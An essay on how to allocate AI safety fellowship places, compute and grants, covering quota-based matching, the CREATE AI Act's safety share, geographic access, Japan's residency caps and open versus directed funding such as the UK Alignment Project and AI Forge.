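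A programme can reasonably decide that a complaint like Ben's doesn't count, because his move would leave governance empty. But floors can still cause trouble. Suppose the evaluations stream and a control stream have one seat each. Ana prefers evaluations and Ben prefers control, but the evaluations mentor prefers Ben and the control mentor prefers Ana. Both applicants put governance last, and one of them has to go there.

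If Ana goes to governance and Ben to control, Ana can object that the control mentor wanted her more. If Ben goes to evaluations instead, the control seat he would rather have stays empty, even though moving him there wouldn't affect the floor. Sending Ben to governance leads to the same two problems with the names reversed. The programme must accept either unfairness, where someone loses a seat to a person the mentor likes less, or waste, where a wanted seat stays empty needlessly.

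*Strategyproof Matching with Minimum Quotas* (Fragiadakis, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2016) introduces two ways to handle this conflict. Both build on deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to their favourite stream, each stream provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Both are strategyproof, meaning no applicant can gain by lying about their preferences.

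Their extended-seat method divides each stream's seats into regular seats, equal in number to the stream's minimum, and extra seats. With ten applicants and minimums that add up to four, at most six people can hold extra seats across the whole programme. The other four have to fill the regular seats, so every stream reaches its minimum. The method avoids unfairness but can waste seats.

The multistage method puts applicants in a fixed order and holds back enough people at the end to fill the minimums. It matches the rest by deferred acceptance, works out how many people the streams still need, and repeats the process with those it held back. This avoids waste, but an applicant near the end of the order can lose a seat to someone the mentor likes less. A programme using this method has to justify the order, which is easier if it comes from a lottery or a trusted score.

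Both methods assume that every applicant will accept any stream and every stream will accept any applicant. This may be reasonable for army cadets, but fellows can leave and mentors can refuse to supervise someone. A fellowship programme could use the methods only among people and streams that had agreed in advance to accept any match, or it could choose a soft floor.

Economists who study school admissions call soft floors *reserves*. Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim compared them with ceilings on the majority group in *Effective Affirmative Action in School Choice* (2013). Suppose the organisers of a stream with five seats want to include people from outside computer science. They can admit at most three computer scientists, or they can give outsiders priority for two seats. If only one outsider applies, the ceiling leaves a seat empty, while the reserve lets another computer scientist take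 it. That may free a seat elsewhere and give somebody else a better match. Hafalir and colleagues proved that, under deferred acceptance, every applicant does at least as well with reserves as with the corresponding ceilings. Ceilings can also hurt the group they are meant to help, because the people they turn away compete with that group for other seats.

Ehlers, Hafalir and colleagues (2014) studied floors and ceilings together in *School Choice with Controlled Choice Constraints*. An assignment that is both fair and free of waste may not exist when the limits are hard, but one always exists when they are soft. Under soft limits, groups below their floor get the highest priority, groups between their floor and ceiling come next, and groups already at their ceiling come last. A group can still exceed its ceiling if nobody else wants the seats. However, soft limits don't guarantee the floor,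 which may go unmet if too few people from that group apply.

In these two papers, floors and ceilings apply to types of applicant, but a fellowship that wants more governance research usually has to guarantee places in governance streams. The school models fit a shared computing pool more closely, because each applicant proposes a topic and the allocator can give some topics priority.

### The safety share in the CREATE AI Act

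The CREATE AI Act, a bill in the US Congress, would give NAIRR, the national AI research resource, a permanent legal basis. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Don Beyer (Democrat) introduced in March 2025 would also have reserved some of NAIRR's compute for safety and related work.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) would have required NAIRR's managers to provide "a significant percentage" of each year's compute to projects focused mainly on the privacy, ethics, safety, security or trustworthiness of AI systems, on reducing risks, or on any other topic that showed a project to be in the public interest. The managers would also have had to consider these topics in every decision about access to compute and, when demand exceeded supply, give projects on them priority in the ranking.

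The share looks like a strict minimum, since the bill had no provision for releasing compute that suitable projects didn't use. But the bill didn't say how large the share had to be, and the public-interest category was so wide that a manager could reasonably have counted NAIRR's projects on agricultural pests and cervical cancer. NAIRR could therefore have met the minimum without supporting any research on making AI systems safe.

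The priority rule might have mattered more than the share, because it had no upper limit. If safety projects had asked for 60% of the compute in a year of shortage, they would have come first for all of that 60% under a strict reading of the rule, but would only have had some preference in close decisions under a weaker one.

Either way, the pool is fairly small. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the 2026 spending package included $30 million for the NAIRR pilot. Ten percent of that would be $3 million, enough to pay the compute budgets of about 50 Anthropic fellows. Contributions from NAIRR's partners could make that share worth considerably more.

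The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) replaces the bill's entire original text, and the version dated 22 June drops both the reserved share and the priority rule. It also removes the testing and evaluation of AI systems from NAIRR's purposes, and would make NAIRR permanent only if the director of NSF judges the pilot a success. NSF would still have to review NAIRR's resources for safety concerns, and new users would get training on the safety and trustworthiness of AI systems, but neither provision guarantees anyone compute.

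On 25 June the House Science Committee adopted Obernolte's substitute by voice vote and approved the bill 29–0. It lists only one further amendment, about making NAIRR's resources work together, so the approved text almost certainly lacks the reserved share. The committee describes the substitute as making "conforming and technical changes", but removing a guarantee is a substantive change.

The U.S. Senate's version, the *CREATE AI Act* (2026), doesn't restore it. The bill doesn't mention AI safety, and it leaves the process for choosing users to an office within NSF. A press release from the Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), nevertheless says the legislation will also focus on safety, reliability and trustworthiness.

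NSF could still reserve compute for safety research by policy under either version. It could choose a percentage, define eligible work more narrowly and release unused GPU-hours, all of which would improve on the 2025 clause. But a later director could cancel the policy without asking Congress.

The bill is not yet law. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed no action on it after the committee vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said then that he might combine them with the rest of his AI package for a vote in December. On 24 November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

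Committee approval is not a strong sign that the bill will pass. The same committee advanced an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), and that version never became law. If the current bill does not pass before this Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The sponsors could then restore the reserved share, preferably specifying its size.

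## How far should places and compute be spread across countries?

A reserved share of NAIRR would help only researchers in the United States. The NAIRR Pilot requires all users, including project leaders, to work through an eligible organisation physically based there. Eligibility depends on where people work rather than their nationality, so a Kenyan student at an American university may qualify. Applicants also need an institutional email address, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, so many independent researchers in Berkeley are excluded too. NAIRR's first call gave priority to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, as NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot* explains, so one of the few public pools of compute to prioritise safety was closed to most of the world.

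### Who can take up a place?

Fellowships have looser rules, but the largest ones are concentrated in a few cities. MATS runs in Berkeley and London, and most of its fellows have worked from Berkeley. It accepts people of any nationality and provides J-1 exchange visas for the United States, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. People who can't get an American visa can probably go to London instead, but only if they can arrange their own entry to Britain, because MATS offers no visa support there. MATS decides on remote places case by case, based mainly on the mentor's preference. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for its fellows, who need the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

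MATS says roughly half of its fellows are international. This shows that the programme is open to foreigners, but not how many people it recruits from poorer countries, because a Canadian graduate, an Indian doctoral student already at Stanford and an engineer applying from Lagos might all count as international. Figures on where people lived when they applied would be more useful.

Smaller groups train people elsewhere. They include the ILINA Program in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town, the Singapore AI Safety Hub and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub. SPAR and AI Safety Camp work online, so participants don't have to move, though a 10 a.m. meeting in California is at 1 or 2 a.m. in Singapore.

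### Where are the computers?

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu surveyed nine large cloud companies to find out which countries host the chips used for AI, using a method they had introduced in 2024 in *Compute North vs. Compute South*. They counted 225 "cloud regions" (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 27 of the 132 were in the European Union, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa.

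ITPro reports 33 host countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training models and nine had only chips for running them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* reports 32 and adds that more than 150 nations have virtually no access to the computing power needed to train modern models.

The United States has only a fifth of the cloud regions in this count, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were there in May 2025. The figures differ partly because the Oxford researchers looked only at public clouds, and partly because their method records which types of chip a location has but not how many, so a small site counts as much as an enormous one. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* calls the lack of chip quantities the method's main limitation.

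A safety researcher doesn't need to live near the chips. The OECD gives three reasons why location matters: quick responses for users, local jobs and investment, and a government's legal control over the machines. None of these makes much difference to someone in Nairobi who rents eight GPUs in Frankfurt and leaves an experiment running overnight. That researcher is more likely to be held back by the price, the eligibility rules or the lack of an institution to pay the bill. So the map is a better guide to which governments can regulate compute than to who can do a fellow's project.

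Hosting data centres doesn't guarantee a country's independence. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* examines 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimates that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment. The US government may be able to regulate those data centres through their operators. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index from the Washington think-tank CNAS, finds that more than three-fifths of national AI projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve a US company.

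Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country uses several suppliers and partners and makes sure it can move its work between them. A safety funder could do the same on a small scale by offering credits that researchers can spend with more than one cloud company.

### How much talent goes unused?

The best evidence that able people in poorer countries miss out on research careers comes from mathematics. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. The contest gives teenagers from every country the same six problems, with a maximum of 42 points, so it provides a common measure of ability. Agarwal and Gaule looked up each contestant's later doctorate in mathematics, along with publications and citations up to 2015. They then estimated an equation of this form:

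outcome = a × score + b × income group + year effect + error

Each contestant's income group is that of the country they represented. The coefficient b shows how much contestants from low-income countries, for example, differed from those with the same score from high-income countries. This comparison is meaningful because scores predict research. Each extra point was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate and 2.6% more publications.

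At equal scores, contestants from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate and about half as likely to earn one from a top-ten department. Agarwal and Gaule report that these contestants also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. The 34% is an approximation based on a coefficient of −0.337 in an equation that uses the logarithm of publications plus one. Converting the coefficient exactly gives about 29%. The gaps were smaller for contestants from middle-income countries.

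To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and Gaule multiplied each group's share of contestants by its publication gap:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10

"Invisible Geniuses" concludes that publications by olympiad contestants could be 10% higher, and citations 17% higher. It describes this as the gain from closing the gap for low-income countries, but the sum also includes the two middle-income groups. Low-income countries alone account for a little under 4% of publications.

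The study can't establish why the gap exists. Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and a talented graduate there may need a better-paid job. Contestants from those countries may also have cared less about mathematics for its own sake. Or they may have trained harder for the olympiad, in which case the same score would reflect slightly less ability. Agarwal and Gaule searched for the current jobs of the 2,272 medallists and found no sign that those from low-income and lower-middle-income countries were more likely to be academics in other subjects or to hold visible jobs in industry, which makes it less likely that they had moved to another science.

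The 34% figure can't be applied directly to AI safety. These contestants left school by 2000, and a teenager in Accra can now read the same papers as one in Berkeley. Mathematics is also only one of the skills that safety research uses. On the other hand, the study leaves out everyone who never reached an olympiad. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's people but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medallists, so undiscovered talent may be a bigger loss than contestants who drop out.

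If a fellowship has a fixed number of places, its organisers also have to consider whom each newcomer would displace. Suppose Amina would produce research worth 10 points with a place and 6 without, while Tom would produce 11 with a place and 10 without. Tom is the stronger researcher, but a place adds 4 points to Amina's work and only 1 to his. Together they produce 20 points if Amina gets the place and 17 if Tom does. People with few other opportunities may therefore be good choices even when their applications are slightly weaker. This argument can fail if Amina has no job or colleagues to go to afterwards, because the benefit of the place may not last.

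### Languages, legitimacy and dependence

A safeguard that works in English may fail in Yoruba or Quechua, and an English-speaking team may never notice. People who know a country's languages, institutions and recent politics can better test whether a model gives dangerous or misleading answers there. This is a good reason to spread evaluations and governance research across countries. It applies much less to interpretability, since researchers can study a model's neurons equally well anywhere. For a small evaluation, a programme might do better to hire a fluent speaker for a month than to open a local office.

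Supporters also argue that spreading places and compute across countries would make AI safety research more legitimate. AI systems affect people everywhere, and governments may be slow to trust safety standards that depend entirely on research from the United States and Britain. But a hub in another country gives that country little influence if people in Berkeley still choose the topics. Giving people from other countries seats on the panel that selects mentors would probably do more for legitimacy than giving them the same number of fellowships, and would cost far less.

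Dependence on one government is a more practical worry. If the United States stopped issuing J-1 visas to researchers, MATS would lose its main way of bringing foreigners to Berkeley. Suppose each of two host countries has a 10% chance of barring foreign fellows in a given year. A programme with one hub then has a 10% chance of losing access for all its foreign fellows. Having a hub in each country cuts that to 1%, provided the countries decide independently and each hub could take the other's fellows. London doesn't yet provide this protection for fellows who would need help with a British visa.

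### The case for a few hubs

Experienced mentors are scarce, many already work near Berkeley or London, and moving fellows is easier than persuading mentors to move. This is a reason to place fellows near those cities, but a weaker one than it seems. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages on Slack, and a fellow in Nairobi could have both.

The fellow in Nairobi would miss day-to-day contact with the cohort and other safety researchers, which MATS describes as a core part of the programme. People in the same office can help each other with failed experiments and hear about jobs and unpublished results. Splitting a cohort of 120 into three separate groups of 40 cuts the number of possible pairs of fellows in the same place from 7,140 to 2,340. Most of the lost pairs don't matter, because nobody can work closely with 119 colleagues, but a group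 of four may have nobody who understands a member's problem. This favours a few hubs of reasonable size over many tiny ones.

Each hub also has fixed costs, such as an office, local staff and legal advice. Suppose these come to $500,000 a year and each place costs another $50,000. A programme with $6 million can offer 110 places at one hub, 100 across two or 80 across four. Lower living costs can change the result. If a place in a new city cost $35,000, the saving of $15,000 per fellow would cover the fixed costs once the hub had 34 fellows. With ten fellows, the hub would save only $150,000, so the programme would need to believe the new location brought in people or knowledge worth another $350,000.

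### Equal access, equal shares or a floor?

People who agree that compute and training places should be spread "fairly" across countries may want different things. *Equal access* means that everyone can apply and is held to the same standard. *Equal shares* means that each country or region gets the same amount. A *need-based floor* guarantees more to countries or regions that have little.

Suppose 90 places are available and three regions have 120, 40 and 20 qualified applicants, all equally good. The table shows how many places each region gets and the chance that a qualified applicant from that region gets one.

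| Rule | Region A (120 applicants) | Region B (40) | Region C (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | 60 (50%) | 20 (50%) | 10 (50%) |
| Equal shares | 30 (25%) | 30 (75%) | 20 (100%) |
| Floor of 18 for Region C | 54 (45%) | 18 (45%) | 18 (90%) |

Giving each region an equal share leaves ten places empty, because Region C has only 20 qualified people for its 30 places. It also makes getting in three times as hard from Region A as from Region B. There are nearly 200 countries, so a programme like MATS, with about 120 fellows, couldn't give every country even one place.

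Equal access avoids both problems, but it doesn't help people who never had the chance to become qualified. Access can also be equal in the rules but not in practice. An applicant who cannot get a visa can't take up a place in Berkeley, even if the program accepts applications from all nationalities. Removing obstacles like this is the way to spread places with the fewest drawbacks, since it needs no quota and brings in people who already meet the standard.

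Reserving a minimum share of places for some countries requires defining both need and who counts as belonging to a country. If a programme reserved places for citizens of low-income countries, someone who had lived in California for ten years could take one. Basing eligibility on current residence or institution would target the places more accurately, but it would exclude people who had moved only a year earlier because their own country had no mentors.

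### A share by law and a share by contribution

For decades, the US government has used a need-based floor for research funding. NSF's Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR) supports states and territories that have received little of the agency's research money. A state generally qualifies if its share over a recent period was 0.75% or less, and about half of the states do. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 told NSF to direct, as far as practicable, a rising share of its research funding to institutions in these places, from 15.5% in 2023 to 20% in 2029.

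The qualification "as far as practicable" makes this a fairly soft floor. But a state that improves enough to pass the 0.75% threshold stops qualifying, and its grants no longer count towards the target, so NSF has to find more good proposals in the states that remain. A fellowship programme with a floor for "countries without a safety hub" would have the same problem when one of those countries built a hub. It could avoid this by reducing that country's support over several years.

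The ALMA telescope in Chile divides its observing time by contribution. North America and Europe are each entitled to 33.75%, East Asia to 22.5% and Chile, as host, to 10%. Astronomers rank proposals on scientific merit, and the observatory then considers these shares when scheduling them. A proposal from one region can therefore get time ahead of a higher-ranked one from a region that has used up its share.

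ALMA's arrangement gives governments a reason to pay for an instrument that none of them might have built alone. Kempner similarly gives faculty who help buy GPUs a larger share of its cluster. An international computing pool for safety research could attract partners in the same way, but the countries with the least compute would get the least time. A partial solution might be to let countries earn time by contributing something other than money. Chile gets its share of ALMA for providing one of the best sites in the world for a radio telescope, and a country might contribute cheap electricity to a computing pool.

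### Japan's limits on city hospitals

Japan has tried to help rural areas by limiting training places elsewhere. Medical graduates there apply for hospital training through a national matching system, and too many wanted to work in cities. In 2008 the government capped the number of trainees in each of the 47 prefectures. To meet a prefecture's cap, the system reduced the number of trainees each hospital there could take.

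Kamada and Kojima (2015), in *Efficient Matching under Distributional Constraints*, found that dividing a regional cap into fixed limits for each hospital can leave doctors without jobs unnecessarily. In one of their examples, a prefecture has a cap of ten doctors and two hospitals, each with room for ten. The system limits each hospital to five. Three doctors will work only at the first hospital and seven only at the second. The second hospital takes five and rejects two, although the prefecture is still two short of its cap.

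Kamada and Kojima propose a form of deferred acceptance with flexible targets. At each step, hospitals provisionally accept applicants up to their targets. Hospitals in the same prefecture then take turns accepting one more applicant each, until the prefecture reaches its cap or no suitable applicants are left. In the example, all ten doctors get a job. They proved that no doctor does worse under this method than under Japan's system, and that doctors can't gain by misstating their preferences.

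A fellowship programme could easily make the same mistake. If it allowed ten places in Berkeley and gave two streams five each, it might reject two good applicants to one stream while the other had two empty places. It should apply the limit to Berkeley as a whole and let either stream fill any remaining place.

The flexible method makes better use of a cap, but a cap may still be the wrong policy. In *Evaluating the Efficiency of Regulation in Matching Markets with Distributional Disparities*, Ikegami, Iwasaki and colleagues (2025) used Japanese matching data from 2016 to 2019 to estimate what doctors and hospitals wanted, then simulated the 2017 match under different rules. With the caps, 86.8% of doctors found a place. Without them, 91.2% did, but three of the 15 rural prefectures in the study received fewer trainees than they did with the caps.

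A subsidy of about $400 a month for each trainee in the targeted prefectures, or 10–20% of a typical salary, solved that problem. Every rural prefecture kept at least as many trainees as it had under the caps, and the overall match rate stayed at 91.2%. In the simulation, caps reduced the combined benefit to doctors and hospitals by about 2.6 billion yen a month, while subsidies reduced it by no more than 7 million yen, including their cost to the government. Kamada and Kojima's flexible method also did much worse than subsidies.

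These numbers come from a model, and Ikegami and colleagues had to infer each hospital's true capacity for trainees from the highest number of places it had reported over several years. They also considered only subsidies large enough to match what the caps had achieved, and a more ambitious goal would cost more. But the gap between the two policies is so large that moderate errors are unlikely to reverse it.

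An AI safety programme should be less confident that a small subsidy would be enough. Many of the Japanese graduates who needed persuading already studied near a rural hospital, where trained doctors were ready to supervise them. An extra $400 a month might persuade a MATS fellow to work from Cape Town instead of London, but it would not provide a mentor or colleagues there. But limiting the number of fellows in Berkeley would not provide them either, and it would also turn away people who could do good work.

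### Moving people, sending compute or building up mentors

Bringing people to an existing hub is the fastest way to use talent from elsewhere, because the mentors and colleagues are already there. For winter 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $19,200 for 12 weeks and pays for travel, housing and weekday meals, so most of the remaining obstacles are visas and family commitments. A fellow's home country may lose out if its best researchers never return. Their absence hinders the reduction of risk worldwide only if they would have done something at home that others couldn't, such as advising the government or training students.

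Funders can send compute abroad without anyone needing a visa. This works well for researchers who know which experiments to run but can't afford them. A grant of $12,000 in credits, the compute budget that MATS gave each fellow in summer 2026, costs the funder the same whether the recipient is in Oxford or Kampala. It may matter more in Kampala, where the researcher's university is less likely to have a cluster. But compute doesn't make up for a shortage of mentors, since someone without a mentor may spend the credits on a badly designed experiment.

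Local mentors can address that shortage, but they take years to develop. Suppose a new hub starts with two mentors who each take four fellows a year, and one fellow in eight becomes a local mentor three years later. The hub has a third mentor in year four and a fourth in year five. If half of the new mentors leave for California, the hub doesn't have four mentors until about year seven. A funder who judges the hub after two years will see 16 former fellows and no new mentors, and may close it just before the first of them is ready to mentor.

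Agarwal and Gaule draw a similar distinction for mathematics. They think fellowships and university places for exceptionally talented people would be fairly cheap, while improving research and training in poorer countries could cost much more. Improving local research and training also helps people who don't want to emigrate and makes research a more attractive career for later generations.

Programmes can combine the two approaches. MATS lets fellows do its funded extension remotely if their mentor agrees. A fellow from Nairobi could spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, get to know the mentor and the cohort, and then continue at home for up to a year. Offering a small bonus for doing this would test the subsidy approach cheaply. The arrangement would probably work better if two or three fellows returned to the same city, because they could work together and start supervising others.

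## Should planners commission the work they want or let applicants compete?

A funder who wants more mentors in Nairobi, or more research on security, can pay a particular group to provide it or invite applications. The first approach is *targeted supply*, in which the planner decides in advance which work or people to support. The second is *open competition*, in which applicants choose the topic and reviewers rank them against each other. Most programmes fall somewhere between the two.

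### From open to directed

The table lists five methods, starting with the one that leaves the most up to applicants. In regranting, a funder gives several people their own budgets to grant as they see fit. Under programme-manager funding, one employee picks a problem and assembles projects to solve it.

| Method | Who chooses the topic | Who bears the cost of a wrong choice | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
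| Open call | Applicants | Rejected applicants lose their writing time, and the pool loses one grant at a time | Months |
| Call with listed priorities | Applicants, guided by the planner's list | The same, plus researchers whose subject isn't on the list | Months, after the planner has written the list |
| Regranting | Each regranter | That regranter's part of the pool | Days or weeks |
| Programme-manager funding | The manager | The manager's whole budget | Weeks, once the manager has a plan |
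| Direct commission | The planner | The whole commission | Weeks if a suitable team exists, years if not |

Suppose ten regranters control £1 million each, and each has a 30% chance of backing a useless agenda. On average the funder would lose £3 million, the same as if one manager controlled all £10 million with the same chance of error. But the manager has a 30% chance of wasting everything, while ten regranters who judge independently have almost no chance of all being wrong. Regranters who know each other and read the same papers are more likely to make the same mistakes, so the real difference is smaller.

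### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute listed its priorities in the call for proposals for its Alignment Project. The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, about 7.5% of applications.

The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If each of the other 34 countries had sent just two applications, they would have won about five grants in total at the average success rate. They won none, so their applicants probably did worse than average. We can't tell from the totals whether their proposals were weaker or the reviewers preferred familiar institutions.

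The UK AI Security Institute asked for work on two problems: how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. It broke these into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute's *Our priority research areas* also invites proposals that address either problem in a way the list doesn't mention. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute focused on areas it thought the safety community "currently underrates", so the list was partly an attempt to correct other funders' judgement.

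Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project began with a short outline of up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the deliverables and 200 on the budget. Reviewers judged whether the work was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to write a full proposal with help from a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors assessed it. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, so this may give them some influence over which outside research goes ahead.

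Winners could receive cloud computing and API credits as well as cash. DIGIT reported that up to £5 million in cloud credits was available at the launch. The institute fits the mix to each project, so theorists don't have to accept GPU-hours they can't use. It has described the fund's £27 million both as the amount available and as the amount it awarded in the first round. If it awarded the full £27 million, the average grant was about £450,000.

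The institute launched the fund on 30 July 2025 and planned to tell applicants its decisions 14 to 16 weeks later. The government announced the winners on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch, though applicants may have heard sooner. Decisions on smaller grants can be faster. The institute's Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000, aimed to decide within about eight to ten weeks of an application, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*. Like the larger fund, it listed priorities but also invited applicants to propose other topics.

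A second round was due to open in summer 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that by August the institute had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A second round would have let the institute target its funding by identifying questions the first had left unanswered and asking for work on those.

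Thinking Machines' stated terms give applicants even more freedom. It suggests topics for research on open-weight models, such as whether fine-tuning can improve a model's ability to defend computers more than its ability to attack them. But it invites applications from anyone whose safety project would go faster with more Tinker credits, so the main limit is the credits themselves.

### AI Forge

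The United States takes a more directed approach with AI Forge, a joint programme of NSF, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets challenges in interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The challenges draw on a January 2026 workshop that brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies.

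One of the 15 challenges is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. Another is to confine an AI agent so that it can't leak data between classification levels. The planner has chosen the problems, but university teams still compete to propose methods.

A US university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle to the AI Forge competition, on one challenge, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, which operates the programme's online platform. A Governing Council invites some teams to present their ideas, then picks the winners, who get 12 months of funding. A letter from the programme's manager, reposted in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, had mentioned awards of $750,000 to $3 million or higher, but the first cycle capped funding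 at $1.5 million per project, with cloud computing provided in addition.

Limiting each university to one abstract saves reviewers work and moves part of the competition inside the university. If 129 institutions each submit one, the challenges will get between eight and nine abstracts on average, but some could get none. The organisers evaluate only the first valid abstract from each university, so researchers who don't coordinate with their colleagues compete to email theirs first. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project to teams worldwide and set no nationality rule for lead researchers in its guidance.

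AI Forge has also taken longer to get going. The US government's AI Action Plan called for the programme in July 2025. The first cycle has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but the platform showed no active projects in late August 2026. The comparison is a little unfair because the Alignment Project's seven months don't include the time the institute spent preparing the call. Still, getting companies and more than fifteen agencies to agree on an agenda is slow.

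### What competition finds

The best reason to let applicants choose is that they know things the planner doesn't. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won an Alignment Project grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying, among other things, what developers can achieve by building systems that forget by design, which employers cannot require of employees. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. A planner might have commissioned research on making training more predictable, but could not have commissioned a test of this method without knowing it existed.

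The institute deserves some of the credit because it had written a list of questions for several disciplines. It is also too early to know whether either project will make AI systems safer.

### What competition costs

Writing proposals takes time that researchers could spend on research. In a survey of leading US universities, academics spent 8% of their working time on grant proposals, or 19% of the time they had for research. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) cite that survey and use the economics of contests to estimate how much of a programme's benefit this effort cancels out.

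In their model, each researcher has a project of value v and decides how strong a proposal to write. A proposal of strength x costs x²/v in lost research, so a strong proposal is easier to write for a good project than for a poor one. Writing also sharpens ideas, which recovers a third of that cost. The researcher chooses x to maximise

v × chance of funding − (2/3) × x²/v.

Suppose reviewers judge perfectly and the funder can support everyone whose project is worth more than some cut-off, v*. Researchers below the cut-off don't apply. Everyone above it writes a proposal just strong enough that someone exactly at the cut-off would gain nothing by matching it. The effort wasted on a project of value v is then

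v*² / v.

If the cut-off is 0.8, a researcher with a project worth 0.9 wastes about 0.71 to get it funded. The table applies this formula to the paper's baseline, where project values run from 0.25 to 1 and poor projects outnumber good ones. The last column adds a personal reward of 0.25, such as prestige or promotion, for winning a grant.

| Share funded | Average value per grant | Wasted effort per grant | Net gain | Net gain with prestige |
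|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 7.5% | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

A more selective funder supports better projects, but applicants waste more effort for each project funded. At the Alignment Project's success rate of 7.5%, the waste cancels 85% of the benefit. Prestige increases the waste, because applicants work harder for the same grants. At the two lower rates, science would be better off without the programme.

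These numbers only illustrate the argument, because Gross and Bergstrom didn't fit their model to data. The two researchers also show that imperfect reviewing reduces waste when few grants are available, since applicants gain less from polishing an excellent proposal if reviewers can't tell it from a very good one. The formula assumes perfect reviewers, so it probably overstates the loss.

The model also gives all lost research equal value. An economist who spends three weeks on an unsuccessful safety proposal loses three weeks of economics research, whereas a full-time safety researcher loses three weeks of safety work. The economist may also have become interested in AI safety. A call that attracts newcomers therefore takes less from the field than the table suggests.

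A short first stage, like the one the Alignment Project used, should save applicants time. If an outline takes three days and a full proposal 15, the project's two stages took applicants about 3,900 days in total, compared with 12,000 if all 800 had written full proposals. But applicants may put more work into a short form when the prize is large. Gross and Bergstrom report that two NSF divisions switched to a two-stage process in 2012 without meaningfully reducing the total workload, and later abandoned the process. When Australia's medical research council halved the length of an application form in 2014, researchers spent more time on their proposals.

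### Can reviewers tell which proposals are best?

The effort is harder to justify because reviewers, though fairly good at rejecting weak proposals, often disagree about the best ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of cases for the poorer applications, but only 33–35% for the top-scoring ones. Reviewers with more expertise in the subject did no better.

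Researchers also measure agreement with a correlation that is 1 if reviewers give each proposal identical ratings and close to 0 if their ratings of the same proposal are hardly more alike than their ratings of different proposals. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine NSF programmes and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

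*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants agreed closely, both before and after discussing the proposals. Where agreement is low, changing the reviewers may not help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that most factors linked to disagreement had small effects.

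Reviewers can agree with each other and still be wrong. A study of more than 130,000 funded applications to the US National Institutes of Health found that those with better scores had more publications and citations. But when Fang and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the top 20% of applications in *Research Funding*, the scores predicted productivity scarcely better than chance. This evidence applies only loosely to AI safety, because publications are a poor measure of whether research prevents harm. But it suggests that reviewers who fund 7.5% of applications can't reliably make the distinctions this requires.

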